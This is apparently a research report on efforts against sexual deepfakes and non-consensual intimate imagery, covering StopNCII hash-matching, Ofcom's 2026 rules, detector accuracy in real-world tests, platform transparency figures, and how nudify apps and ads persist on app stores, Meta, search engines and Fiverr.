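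Edits to a known image also let some copies through. SWGfL tells users that cropping, filters or clipping a video may prevent a match, and that they would need to hash the altered version separately. Matching is weaker for video because StopNCII uses MD5, so any change to the file breaks the match. SWGfL suggests that people also hash a few screenshots, because sites usually show a still image from each video. This may catch the post if the site chose a similar frame.

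StopNCII does not cover encrypted messages, because platforms can't check pictures in messages they can't read. In the Helpline's 2025 figures, private channels such as email, direct messages and WhatsApp accounted for 19.6% of the places where its clients' images appeared, Telegram for about 7% and X for 6.2%. General pornography sites were the largest category, at 26.8%. Some use the hashes, but many do not. Mortimer cites sites, mostly based overseas, that refuse takedown requests, and these sites have little reason to join a voluntary scheme.

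The list can also contain images that should not be on it. Nobody at SWGfL sees what people hash, so only the questions on the form can stop someone from submitting a news photo or a rival's advert. Partners therefore review matches before they act. SWGfL has seen no evidence of malicious use, and none of its partners had complained about false matches by late 2025.

Review works well when someone hashes a news photo, because a moderator can see that it isn't intimate. It works less well if someone hashes an adult performer's own pictures to get them taken down. The moderator would see a nude image that matches the list and could not know that the performer had never opened the case. The absence of complaints from partners is weak evidence against this kind of misuse, because the performer might not know why her picture had disappeared. SWGfL has begun to let partners tag hashes as confirmed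 or false, which should help catch plain errors and help smaller platforms that have few moderators.

### Ofcom makes it an expectation

Until 2026, platforms in the UK could choose whether to use hash-matching for intimate images of adults. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, decided to recommend it in the codes of practice that accompany the Online Safety Act 2023 (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). Ofcom judged that the evidence suggested matching was effective, and set StopNCII as the standard other databases should equal or beat. It expects the measure to "materially reduce the prevalence" of this abuse. Much of the public evidence consists of the hash and match counts above, and much of it comes from SWGfL, which runs StopNCII and charges partners towards its costs.

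Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a service that lets users share images should use hash-matching if it is at high risk of intimate image abuse and is a pornography site, a file-sharing or file-storage service, or a service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Services with more than seven million monthly UK users, which Ofcom defines as large, should use it even if their risk is only medium. A parallel measure covers large general search engines. High-risk pornography sites are in scope whatever their size. However, services initially assess their own risk, and the recommendation applies only where matching is "technically feasible".

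Services should use perceptual matching, except for video when their database supports only exact video hashes, as StopNCII's does. They should check existing material within a reasonable time, and new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should also add any intimate image abuse they find by other means to their databases. These measures go further than US law, which requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of a validly reported image.

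How much a service must check by hand depends largely on whether a hash is verified, meaning that somebody had already determined the image to be intimate image abuse when its hash entered the database. Most StopNCII hashes are unverified, because only the person who made the hash has seen the picture. When an upload first matches an unverified hash, the service should review the upload before treating it as illegal. It may remove later matches without review, depending on how much it trusts the system.

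If the reviewer decides that the picture isn't intimate image abuse, the service should try to get the hash removed, but only if the two hashes are identical, since a near match may be a different picture. Ofcom also expects human moderators to check an "appropriate proportion" of matches. It sets no number, but in its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) it advises more review where a service uses unverified hashes or has set a loose threshold to catch more copies.

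The same guidance describes the moderator's task as deciding whether the picture is an intimate image, and does not mention checking for consent. Ofcom does ask services to consider how a mistake would affect users, including through lost income, which matters to performers. Users can also appeal.

Services should review at least every six months whether their balance between precision and recall is right, and keep a written record of how they chose it. These records could supply the data missing from the public debate, but the measure does not require services to publish them.

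The measure came into force on 30 September 2026. A service may use other methods if it can show that they work equally well. Three weeks before the deadline, Ofcom (2026) warned that breaches of the underlying duties can bring fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue. It opened an enforcement programme at the same time (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026), focusing on adult sites and instant messaging services because it considers their risk especially high. But the measure covers only content that users share publicly, so on a messaging service it may reach a large open channel but not a picture sent privately to friends.

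On 26 October, Ofcom opened investigations into whether the providers of two adult services, which it did not name because of the nature of the sites, took proportionate steps to keep illegal intimate images off their services and to take them down quickly. By then it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were installing StopNCII's system, which is the clearest sign so far that sites that had not joined voluntarily will do so under a legal duty. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead, which keeps most British users from seeing the images but leaves them available to everyone else.

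## How much do platforms find without a report?

A new deepfake matches nothing on a hash list. To find it before anyone reports it, a platform has to judge whether the picture is sexual, whether AI made or altered it, and whether the person shown consented. Software recognises nudity well, but it is much less reliable at recognising AI images, and it cannot determine consent.

### Nudity, AI and consent

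Companies have used software to find nudity for years, and much of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what breaks their rules. Meta's software flagged the video of the woman in the tight dress, for example, but Meta and the Oversight Board disagreed about whether it broke a rule.

Companies can look for AI images with a detector, which checks for traces that image generators leave in a picture, such as unnatural fine texture. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose AI models, which read both text and images, by asking them whether a picture is real. Neither kind of software can establish that the person in a fake exists, and Meta cited doubt on that point when it defended leaving that video up.

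An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, but the words around it may help. In *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online*, Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues (2026) studied people who share and trade sexual images and found wording that tends to accompany non-consensual sharing. They trained a small language model to recognise it, and the model did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Such software might catch someone who offers to trade pictures of an acquaintance, but it would miss a fake with a neutral caption. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that a request from the victim, though burdensome, is the only way for a platform to be sure that an image is non-consensual.

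If a platform bans every synthetic sexual image of a real person, moderators can act on what they see without having to find out whether that person consented. Meta's rules on bullying and nudity largely impose such a ban. Meta removes sexual imagery by default to keep out non-consensual and underage material, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

A ban on all synthetic sexual imagery would burden consenting adults. A performer could not post synthetic images of herself, or license her likeness for them, even with a signed contract. If the platform enforced the ban with a detector, she might also lose ordinary photos that she had retouched with AI, because some tests count AI enhancement as alteration. The ban would take little extra away from her on Facebook and Instagram, which already restrict nudity, but much more on X, which allows adult content.

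X presumes that a person shown in explicit material did not consent to it, unless she posts the image herself. That exception makes the rule easier on performers, but an impersonator could exploit it by opening an account in the name of the person shown.

Harlan and colleagues point out that Meta, Reddit and Google use a different shortcut and count only non-commercial material as NCII. In effect, these platforms treat a past sale as consent, which can leave a performer unprotected if she withdraws her consent to a scene she once sold. OnlyFans, by contrast, accepts that commercial material can become NCII if the person depicted withdraws consent.

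### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detectors do very well on the image collections that researchers use to develop them, and much worse on pictures from the open web. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. The set included only images with photorealistic faces. Detectors were scored by AUC, where 1 means the detector always ranks fakes above genuine images and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three freely available image detectors had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on their original tests, but scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the new images.

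Commercial detectors did better. The team tested eight of them on images, using versions from December 2024, and the best classified 82% correctly. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which the team considered achievable because its own trained labellers disagreed on fewer than one image in ten. The contracts with the vendors required anonymity, so platforms can't learn which detector came first.

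The gap remains in later tests. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced a set of 10,000 real and generated images from four social platforms and attributed part of the problem to image size. Many detectors work on images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas images online can have several million pixels. Loss of quality also matters. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most freely available detectors.

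The most recent large test is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). It used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the genuine photographs. On a measure that gives equal weight to fakes and genuine pictures, one detector scored 60.6%, compared with an average of 95% on eight earlier benchmarks.

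Eight general-purpose models caught an average of 51.9% of the fakes, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall, catching 60% of the fakes with 1.6% false alarms. These figures may understate what such models can do, because the researchers turned their step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low. The detectors and models often missed the same fakes. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors and models classified the image as real.

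General-purpose models sometimes succeeded because they had information about the event pictured. One classified a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire as fake partly because it had information that the sign had survived. No model has comparable information about a schoolteacher shown in a sexual deepfake. The models also used the context around a picture. For 126 images that came with captions or other parts of a post, Gemini caught 77.8% with that context and 60.3% without it. A platform has the whole post, which should help, although someone posting a deepfake has no reason to label it as one.

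Yu and colleagues also found that most detectors missed small edits to genuine photographs, even when they correctly accepted the originals. Nudified images are also edited photographs, in which the face, pose and room may all be genuine. The edit usually covers more of the picture than a removed car or an added face, so it might be easier to detect. Neither test was designed around sexual images, and there seems to be no public evaluation of detectors on sexual deepfakes from real platforms. Companies could train better detectors on the deepfakes they have already removed, but they don't publish the accuracy of any detectors they have built.

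### A thousand images in ten million

When sexual deepfakes are rare, most of the images that even a good detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose people upload 10 million images to a platform in a day, and 1,000 of them are sexual deepfakes. A detector that catches 95% of the deepfakes flags 950. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 images, it raises 99,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images are deepfakes.

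If the platform removed every flagged image, it would take down about 105 lawful images for each deepfake. If moderators instead spent 30 seconds reviewing each flag, one day's uploads would take them about 840 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 lawful images, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate.

The detectors in the published tests would do worse. The table applies their results to the same 10 million uploads.

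| Detector | Deepfakes caught | Lawful images wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 950 (95%) | 99,990 (1%) | 0.9% |
| Best commercial image detector (Chandra and colleagues) | 710 (71%) | about 100,000 (about 1%) | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 600 (60%) | about 157,000 (1.6%) | 0.4% |
| Average of ten specialised detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 276 (27.6%) | about 1.16 million (11.6%) | 0.02% |

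In the test, 99% of the commercial detector's flags were right because about six in ten of the images were fake. If only one image in 10,000 were a deepfake, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong, based on a false alarm rate inferred from its other published scores. A vendor's figure for precision, the share of flags that are right, therefore means little without the share of fakes in the test.

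The table also makes the detectors look better than they are, because it counts every lawful upload as a genuine photograph. Many lawful uploads are AI images of landscapes, cartoons or products, and even a perfect detector of AI images would flag all of them.

Platforms can reduce false flags by filtering for nudity first. Suppose a nudity filter narrows the 10 million images to 200,000 and loses none of the 1,000 deepfakes. The assumed detector would then flag 950 deepfakes and 1,990 other images, so about a third of its flags would be right. But suppose the 200,000 also include 5,000 AI images that show fictional people or adults who agreed to them. The detector would flag 4,750 of those too, and only about one flag in eight would be a sexual deepfake. Even a better AI detector would still flag these images, because they are AI-generated. A moderator would have to find out whether the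 person shown is real and whether she consented.

Automated flags are much more useful where deepfakes are common. Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of the Grok conversations with images in their sample ended in a sexual deepfake. Human reviewers confirmed 1,526 of the 2,643 cases that software had flagged.

### What the companies count

The most useful figures come from X and Reddit, which count non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) separately. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity between July and December 2024 and 143,813 posts removed. Automated systems removed 17,450 of those posts, about 12%, and people removed the rest. The high total is weak evidence of what happens to any one report. In the same year, X removed none of the 25 test images that Li and colleagues reported as non-consensual nudity.

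The number of removals is nearly twice the number of reports. The figures don't show whether X found many of the posts itself or moderators removed several after a single report. X says malicious and inauthentic reporting pushed up the number of reports.

X reports that automated systems made about 97% of its 1,790,852 account suspensions for child sexual exploitation, but none of its 51,449 for non-consensual nudity. One likely reason is that sexual images of children are illegal regardless of consent, so software can act on a match alone, whereas a nude picture of an adult may be lawful.

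X also reports acting against 0.0002% of all posts for non-consensual nudity, or about 20 in every 10 million. That figure includes only the posts X caught, and X says the data "does not attempt to account for false negatives", meaning the posts it missed. If the true share were that low, the assumed detector would correctly flag 19 deepfakes in every 10 million posts and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

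Reddit said in a safety update that its systems had raised 86.4% of the flags on posts and comments that its staff reviewed, and that StopNCII's hashes had helped it find more possible NCII in chat. But the 86.4% figure covers all of Reddit's rules, and over half of the removals by staff were for spam.

Figures like this one are usually called "proactive rates". Meta defines its rate as the share of the material it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. TikTok's version, according to *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, a public dataset of the company's figures, is the share of removed videos that TikTok found before any user report. Both rates leave out material that the company never found.

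Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 sexual deepfakes. Its software finds 99, a user reports one more, and the platform removes all 100. Its proactive rate, the share of removed deepfakes that it found before a user reported them, is 99%, but its software has found only 9.9% of the deepfakes on the platform. If the platform had ignored the user's report, its proactive rate would have been 100%. The rate can therefore rise because the platform finds more deepfakes, because users report fewer, or because the platform acts on fewer reports.

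The South African news site IT-Online reported that in the first quarter of 2026, TikTok found 99.3% of the videos it removed before anyone reported them. It also reported that in the previous quarter, TikTok removed 175 million videos, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and later reinstated 8.4 million. These figures cover violations of all TikTok's rules, so they don't show how much NCII it found. Snapchat and Google don't give a separate figure for NCII either.

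Meta also estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of what people see, which should capture material that its systems missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta credits the fall to large language models, which it used to close gaps in enforcement. But it announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would also use AI to measure prevalence from the next reports onwards, so part of the fall could come from the new method. On Instagram, the figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

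None of this measures NCII, because Meta's nudity figures leave out its separate policy on sexual exploitation, which contains its ban on NCII.

Meta publishes more than most companies about its mistakes. In mid-2026, about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one in eleven on Facebook was wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in one quarter of 2025. Both statements can be true because the second counts mistakes as a share of everything posted. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could wrongly remove up to 200 million of them and stay within 0.1%.

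None of these global reports separates synthetic images from real ones. X states that its non-consensual nudity rule covers both, and it reports a single total. Harlan and colleagues ask platforms to publish separate figures for the two, which would show whether bans on deepfakes work better or worse than older bans on leaked photos.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has required companies to use a common reporting format since early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes the format as a way to compare platforms on matters such as cyber violence. The law covers carmakers' websites as well as social networks such as Facebook, and Mercedes-Benz's *Transparency reports MBI 2026* (2026) lists non-consensual image sharing and non-consensual deepfakes as separate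 categories. Companies must also report the error rates of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

The new format counts what companies did, so it leaves out what they missed. Outsiders also have little way to check the labels, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions omits the content itself for privacy reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a substantial body of research finding that the database makes records available but doesn't make moderation much more transparent.

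### Pushing results down in search

Search engines can reduce the audience for deepfakes without judging every picture, because the search terms supply some of the missing context. A search for a woman's name along with words for fake pornography makes the user's intent clear. Higham wrote in 2024 that Google tries to show news articles and other non-explicit pages for such searches.

Google can also demote whole sites. Its help pages already said that it might do this to sites with many removals of non-consensual explicit imagery before it revised them in 2024, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* recorded. Victims' requests can therefore lead Google to demote pages that nobody has reported, but this could also make lawful pages on the same sites harder to find.

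The only broad measurement of the effect comes from Google, which reported in 2024 that exposure to explicit results had fallen by over 70%. Google published neither a starting level nor a method, so outsiders can't tell how many explicit results remained. PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from Search way easier* later attributed the 70% to filters that start after a successful removal request and said that it applied to the people affected, whereas Google had credited changes to the ranking of results.

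There is little outside evidence. Search Engine Roundtable cited a chart from Semrush, which estimates websites' search traffic, that seemed to show one deepfake site losing visitors. The chart covered only that site and had no comparison, so the drop could have had other causes. Microsoft's count for Bing shows how many images the company acted on, but not how much less often people saw them.

In February 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced a shorter process for removing non-consensual explicit images. People who use it can also ask Google to filter out further explicit results on similar searches, including results they have never seen. This spares victims some of the searching, but they still have to find and report the first image.

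## How do nudify services stay on platforms that ban them?

Removing a sexual deepfake does not affect the nudify service that made it, which may charge less than a dollar for another. Many platforms therefore ban the services as well as the images. Outside researchers can check these bans more easily than bans on images, because sellers must be publicly visible to attract customers.

### A cheap product that runs on other companies' services

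*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites as they stood in August 2024. One researcher went through all of them as a customer would, without buying a subscription, and a second repeated the process on ten as a check. The average price was $0.64 and the lowest was $0.06. On a deepfake forum that has since closed, people who made videos to order charged $87.50 on average.

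Nineteen of the 20 sites focused on women. Nine could also put the person pictured into sexual positions or videos. None checked whether that person had consented, and the seven that required her to be an adult stated this only in their terms of service.

The sites depended on well-known companies. Twelve let customers sign in with Google, and the payment options included Visa, PayPal and Stripe as well as cryptocurrency. Many sites paid commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers. Several also sold access to their software, so a buyer could open another nudify site under a new name without building the technology. Shutting one site therefore does little to reduce the supply.

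Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found the same dependence in a larger sample of 85 sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025). Based on the sites' source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and Google appeared to provide sign-in to 53. Late that year, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that six of ten leading sites still offered Google sign-in. The share with Google sign-in was about 60% in all three samples, which probably overlap. Google may have cut off individual sites, but the figures don't suggest a general withdrawal.

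Indicator estimated that the trade may be worth up to $36 million a year, using outside companies' data about the sites because the operators publish no accounts.

The fullest account of the market is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and online abuse. The institute found 181 nudify sites in March 2026, which together drew over 40 million unique visitors a month. The largest drew over 9 million. Most sites gave away a few images and then sold credits or subscriptions.

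Researchers who followed payments on 28 nudify sites found "pay by card" options that went through intermediaries and settled in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple's or Google's store. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google can therefore process money for services that they ban from their own stores.

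### How customers arrive

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated how visitors reached the ten busiest nudify sites, which received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route to the site | Share of visits | Platform rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.5% | None applies |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Google's bans on ads and on fake images of a person do not plainly cover a link to the tool |
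| Links on other websites | 16.1% | Depends on the website |
| Social media | 3.6% | YouTube bans links to sexually explicit sites, and X bans links to harmful or malicious ones |
| Display advertising | 2.7% | Google and Meta ban ads for these services |

Social media and display ads accounted for small shares of visits, but the numbers were still large. Social media brought 5.8 million visits, including 1.8 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X, and display ads brought another 4.4 million.

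These shares probably understate how much ads and social media matter. Someone who taps on an ad once and then returns ten times by typing the address adds one visit to the ad's total and ten to the direct total. CameraForensics' *The rise of nudifying tools and their threats to children* (2025) cites a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, of teenagers who had used or encountered these tools. Among those teenagers, 71% said they had discovered the tools through social media and 53% through search engines, while 70% had used their device's app store. The traffic estimates cover only websites, so they leave out app stores.

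### App stores

In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Its researchers searched both companies' app stores from new accounts, using seven terms related to undressing, face-swapping and adult AI, and downloaded the first ten apps for each term. They then tried the apps' free features on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Of the 46 apps found in Apple's store, 18 could show the woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's.

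The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the searches on Apple's store, the first result was an ad for a nudify app, although Apple bars ads that promote adult themes. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. The searches Apple suggested as the researchers typed led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's suggestions led to two. Across the investigation, 31 apps were rated suitable for minors.

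The apps had 483 million downloads and over $122 million in lifetime revenue. These totals don't measure demand for fake nudes, because most of the apps were general photo and video editors or face-swapping tools that many people use for other purposes. The count also includes apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project argued that these apps break Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. One developer replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and a lawyer for another said Google had investigated its app and found it fully compliant.

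Five months earlier, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had found no apps in either store aimed specifically at making nudes and inferred that the bans had apparently worked. The two findings are compatible because apps sold openly as nudify tools had mostly gone, while apps with another stated purpose would still undress someone when asked. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They got sexual deepfakes from 109 and rated another 16 only partly safe. Indicator reported that many developers kept their store descriptions tame while advertising the sexual uses on pornography sites and social media.

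Apple and Google have removed nudify apps after outsiders identified them. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported finding 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026), and each company then removed more than two dozen. After the April study, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Apple then removed several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026).

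The stores also changed their search functions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps by searching in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. By the autumn, both stores blocked several of the most obvious terms. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) used accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy to search for 14 terms, including ordinary ones for photo and video editing, and tested the first 15 apps for each. It found 135 nudify apps that the accounts could reach, with or without parental controls.

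The researchers searched more widely than in April, so the higher count may not reflect growth in the number of apps. But it does show that apps stay in the store when a search term is blocked. Age limits did little because both stores base an app's rating on the developer's description. Apps on the test phones kept working after the stores removed them.

Some services came back in a milder form. Three apps that had produced nudes for the Tech Transparency Project in January refused to by the spring, but would still edit a photo of a clothed woman to put her in a bikini. Another disappeared from Google's store and returned with a mature rating and a warning about partial nudity.

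Apple tightened its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The new wording explicitly bans apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and is stricter about hidden features. Apple said developers who add nudify tools after its review are using "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". Google said it investigates violations that it detects or that are reported to it, and that it had suspended apps and restricted search terms.

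Apple's explanation fits a case that became public two weeks later. Researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics, working with WIRED, traced a network of apps that posed as everyday tools, such as pet portrait makers. People who found an app in the store saw the harmless version, but those who came through the operator's ads could see a deepfake generator. According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), the researchers linked 444 apps to the network. On 11 September, 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. Apple removed 19 and said they had complied with its rules when it reviewed them. Google had removed most of the network's apps before WIRED asked about them.

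### Search results

*The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), an earlier study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested three common search terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo from the UK. Every search led to a nudify tool within the first 20 results, either directly or through a page that linked to one. Bing ranked a tool first for all three terms, and for one term every result led to a tool. Google and Yahoo varied more, but each ranked a tool first at least once. Offlimits found that Google's first results included pages that listed and promoted nudify sites, so people could still find the sites through those pages if Google removed the sites from its results.

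The three search terms are a small sample from one place and time, but later estimates show a large gap between unpaid and paid search traffic. Unpaid results brought the ten busiest sites 40.3 million visits in three months, compared with 1,406 from paid results. Google's ban on ads for these services may explain the low paid traffic, although sellers also have little reason to pay for visits they already get free.

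Puglielli and Craanen also counted public mentions of 31 nudify tools from June 2020 to July 2025. X accounted for 289,660 of the 410,592 mentions, or about 70%, and automated accounts appeared to cause some of the peaks. Sellers often named defunct tools in their posts to attract people still looking for those tools, so a closed service's reputation can bring customers to its successors.

Publicity can also increase interest in nudify services. In 2019, the creator of an early nudify app withdrew it the day after a news article about it, and requests for such images on the message board 4chan peaked within a week. In 2021, a British MP called for a ban on another service, and Google searches for it and similar tools rose. An identical service has since replaced it. These two cases give investigators a reason to withhold the names of such services, though they don't show that exposure does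 more harm than good.

### Advertisements

Meta bans ads for apps that make non-consensual intimate imagery, and ads that contain nudity or sexually suggestive activity. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong developer that had repeatedly broken these rules. According to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*, Meta alleged that the developer had run more than 87,000 ads through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, changing web addresses and using harmless pictures to get past review. Meta asked the court to keep the developer off its platforms and announced new software to detect such ads.

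Weatherbed notes in *Meta cracks down on nudify apps after being exposed* that Meta sued a developer of AI undressing apps a week after an investigation exposed hundreds of ads for such apps on its platforms. Meta had already removed the developer's ads many times, but the developer had opened new accounts.

Nudify services kept advertising on Meta's platforms. Indicator counted more than 25,000 of their ads there in 2025, at least 9,156 of which ran after 10 September, three months after the lawsuit. In *Don't Look at This Photograph*, Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, identified four separate networks of Facebook pages that advertised such services between August 2025 and March 2026. It also found promotion on Reddit, TikTok, Pinterest, X and YouTube.

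In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* traced thousands of nudify ads to one of the 11 agencies that Meta authorises to sell advertising to Chinese companies. The researchers could do this only for ads shown in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose who paid for an ad. They found 210 Facebook pages that named the agency. Of these, 43 had together run more than 7,600 ads for apps that the researchers confirmed could nudify women.

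Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one of its ads under its policy on child sexual exploitation. After the report, the agency suspended new applications for accounts advertising AI nudify, face-swapping and virtual girlfriend services. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk fines and the loss of their accounts.

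Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, from September 2026, provides the closest thing to an enforcement rate. It found 11,336 ads for nudify websites since February and reported that Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, all but 1,616. This rate doesn't measure how often Meta stops ads before they run, which a ban on advertising needs to do. A removed ad may already have run for days and reached most of the people its buyer paid to reach, and the ads reached millions of users in total.

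At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted web domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to evade moderation and that it would review the ads.

The disguised apps of late 2026 relied on Meta's ads for customers. AI Forensics identified over 84,000 ads since January that matched the network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 ad accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. It also said it had banned the operator in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). The ban evidently did not keep the operator's ads off Facebook and Instagram. The number of ads was similar to the number in Meta's lawsuit over a year earlier, although the two were counted differently.

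### Freelance marketplaces

People can also pay someone else to make the images. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, 2026) studied Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services at fixed prices. Fiverr bans adult content and separately bans deepfakes. The researchers used 21 search phrases to collect 810 listings and confirmed with a language model that 593 offered sexually explicit AI content. They compared these with 1,028 listings from ordinary categories and checked a sample of 200 by hand.

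Of the 593 listings, 87.6% were judged to break Fiverr's rules. Features that could produce deepfakes, such as face-swapping or working from a reference photo, appeared in 82.8%, and 20.7% offered to adapt an AI model to a customer's needs. Only 1.4%, about eight listings, required photos of real people.

The study is limited as evidence about sexual deepfakes because more than half the listings mentioned OnlyFans. Many sellers may have been making fictional models or working for performers who wanted synthetic pictures of themselves. The same sellers could also make a fake of a customer's colleague, but the listings don't show how often customers ask for that.

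About 75% of the sellers of prohibited listings had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in the ordinary categories. The market may be growing fast, as the researchers conclude, but Fiverr may also have removed older sellers, who would be missing from a sample taken at one time. The prohibited listings were easy to find by searching for the right phrases, but they made up only 3.1% of listings in ordinary AI categories, so Fiverr's rules or its categories seem to keep them away from most shoppers.

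### Too hard to stop, or not worth the cost?

The companies say their opponents adapt, and some evidence supports them. Apple's review cannot catch a feature that a developer adds later. A face-swapping app may lack a filter because its developer was careless rather than dishonest. One developer told the Tech Transparency Project that it did not know the AI model behind its app, xAI's Grok, could produce such images. Meta has also missed ads that it has strong reasons to stop. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported that 332 ads containing AI-made sexual images of children had run that year, and that Meta took days to remove them.

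But difficulty does not explain every failure. Meta could have stopped ads for domains and publishers that Indicator had already reported by comparing each new ad's web address or publisher with a list, without interpreting a picture or guessing at consent. A small non-profit typed obvious words into a search box, tried the apps' free features, and found apps that Apple and Google had missed in their app stores. The two companies could run the same test, and repeat it after approval to catch apps that change.

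The usual alternative explanation is that platforms profit from these services. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop these ads before they run but would lose revenue by using it. Apple and Google take a share of what customers spend in apps and also sell ads in their stores. But the sums are small for companies of this size. If the stores took 30% of the $122 million from the April study, they would have earned about $37 million over the apps' lifetimes, mostly from apps with other uses. If nudify sites earned $36 million a year and spent all of it on Meta's ads, the total would equal 0.2% of the $18.35 billion that Meta took from China in 2024.

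The cost of stricter checks is a more plausible motive for lax enforcement than income from nudify services. The Tech Transparency Project cites a December 2025 Reuters report, based on internal Meta documents, that about 19% of Meta's revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Reuters also reported that Meta exempted its Chinese agencies' accounts from immediate action when its automated systems flagged their ads. A check that stopped nudify ads before they ran could also delay many lawful ads and disrupt a business worth more than $3 billion a year. App stores face a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, since they would have to test thousands of photo editors to find the ones that undress people.

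## Where did the users go after Reddit's ban in 2018?

Reddit closed r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018. It could do this in a day because nearly all public discussion of deepfakes took place in that one forum. An app store has a harder job, since it must find a few nudify apps among thousands of photo editors. The oldest post on MrDeepFakes, an independent site for the same material, dates from 15 February. MrDeepFakes became the largest public site for sexual deepfakes and stayed online until 2025.

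### Two months on Reddit

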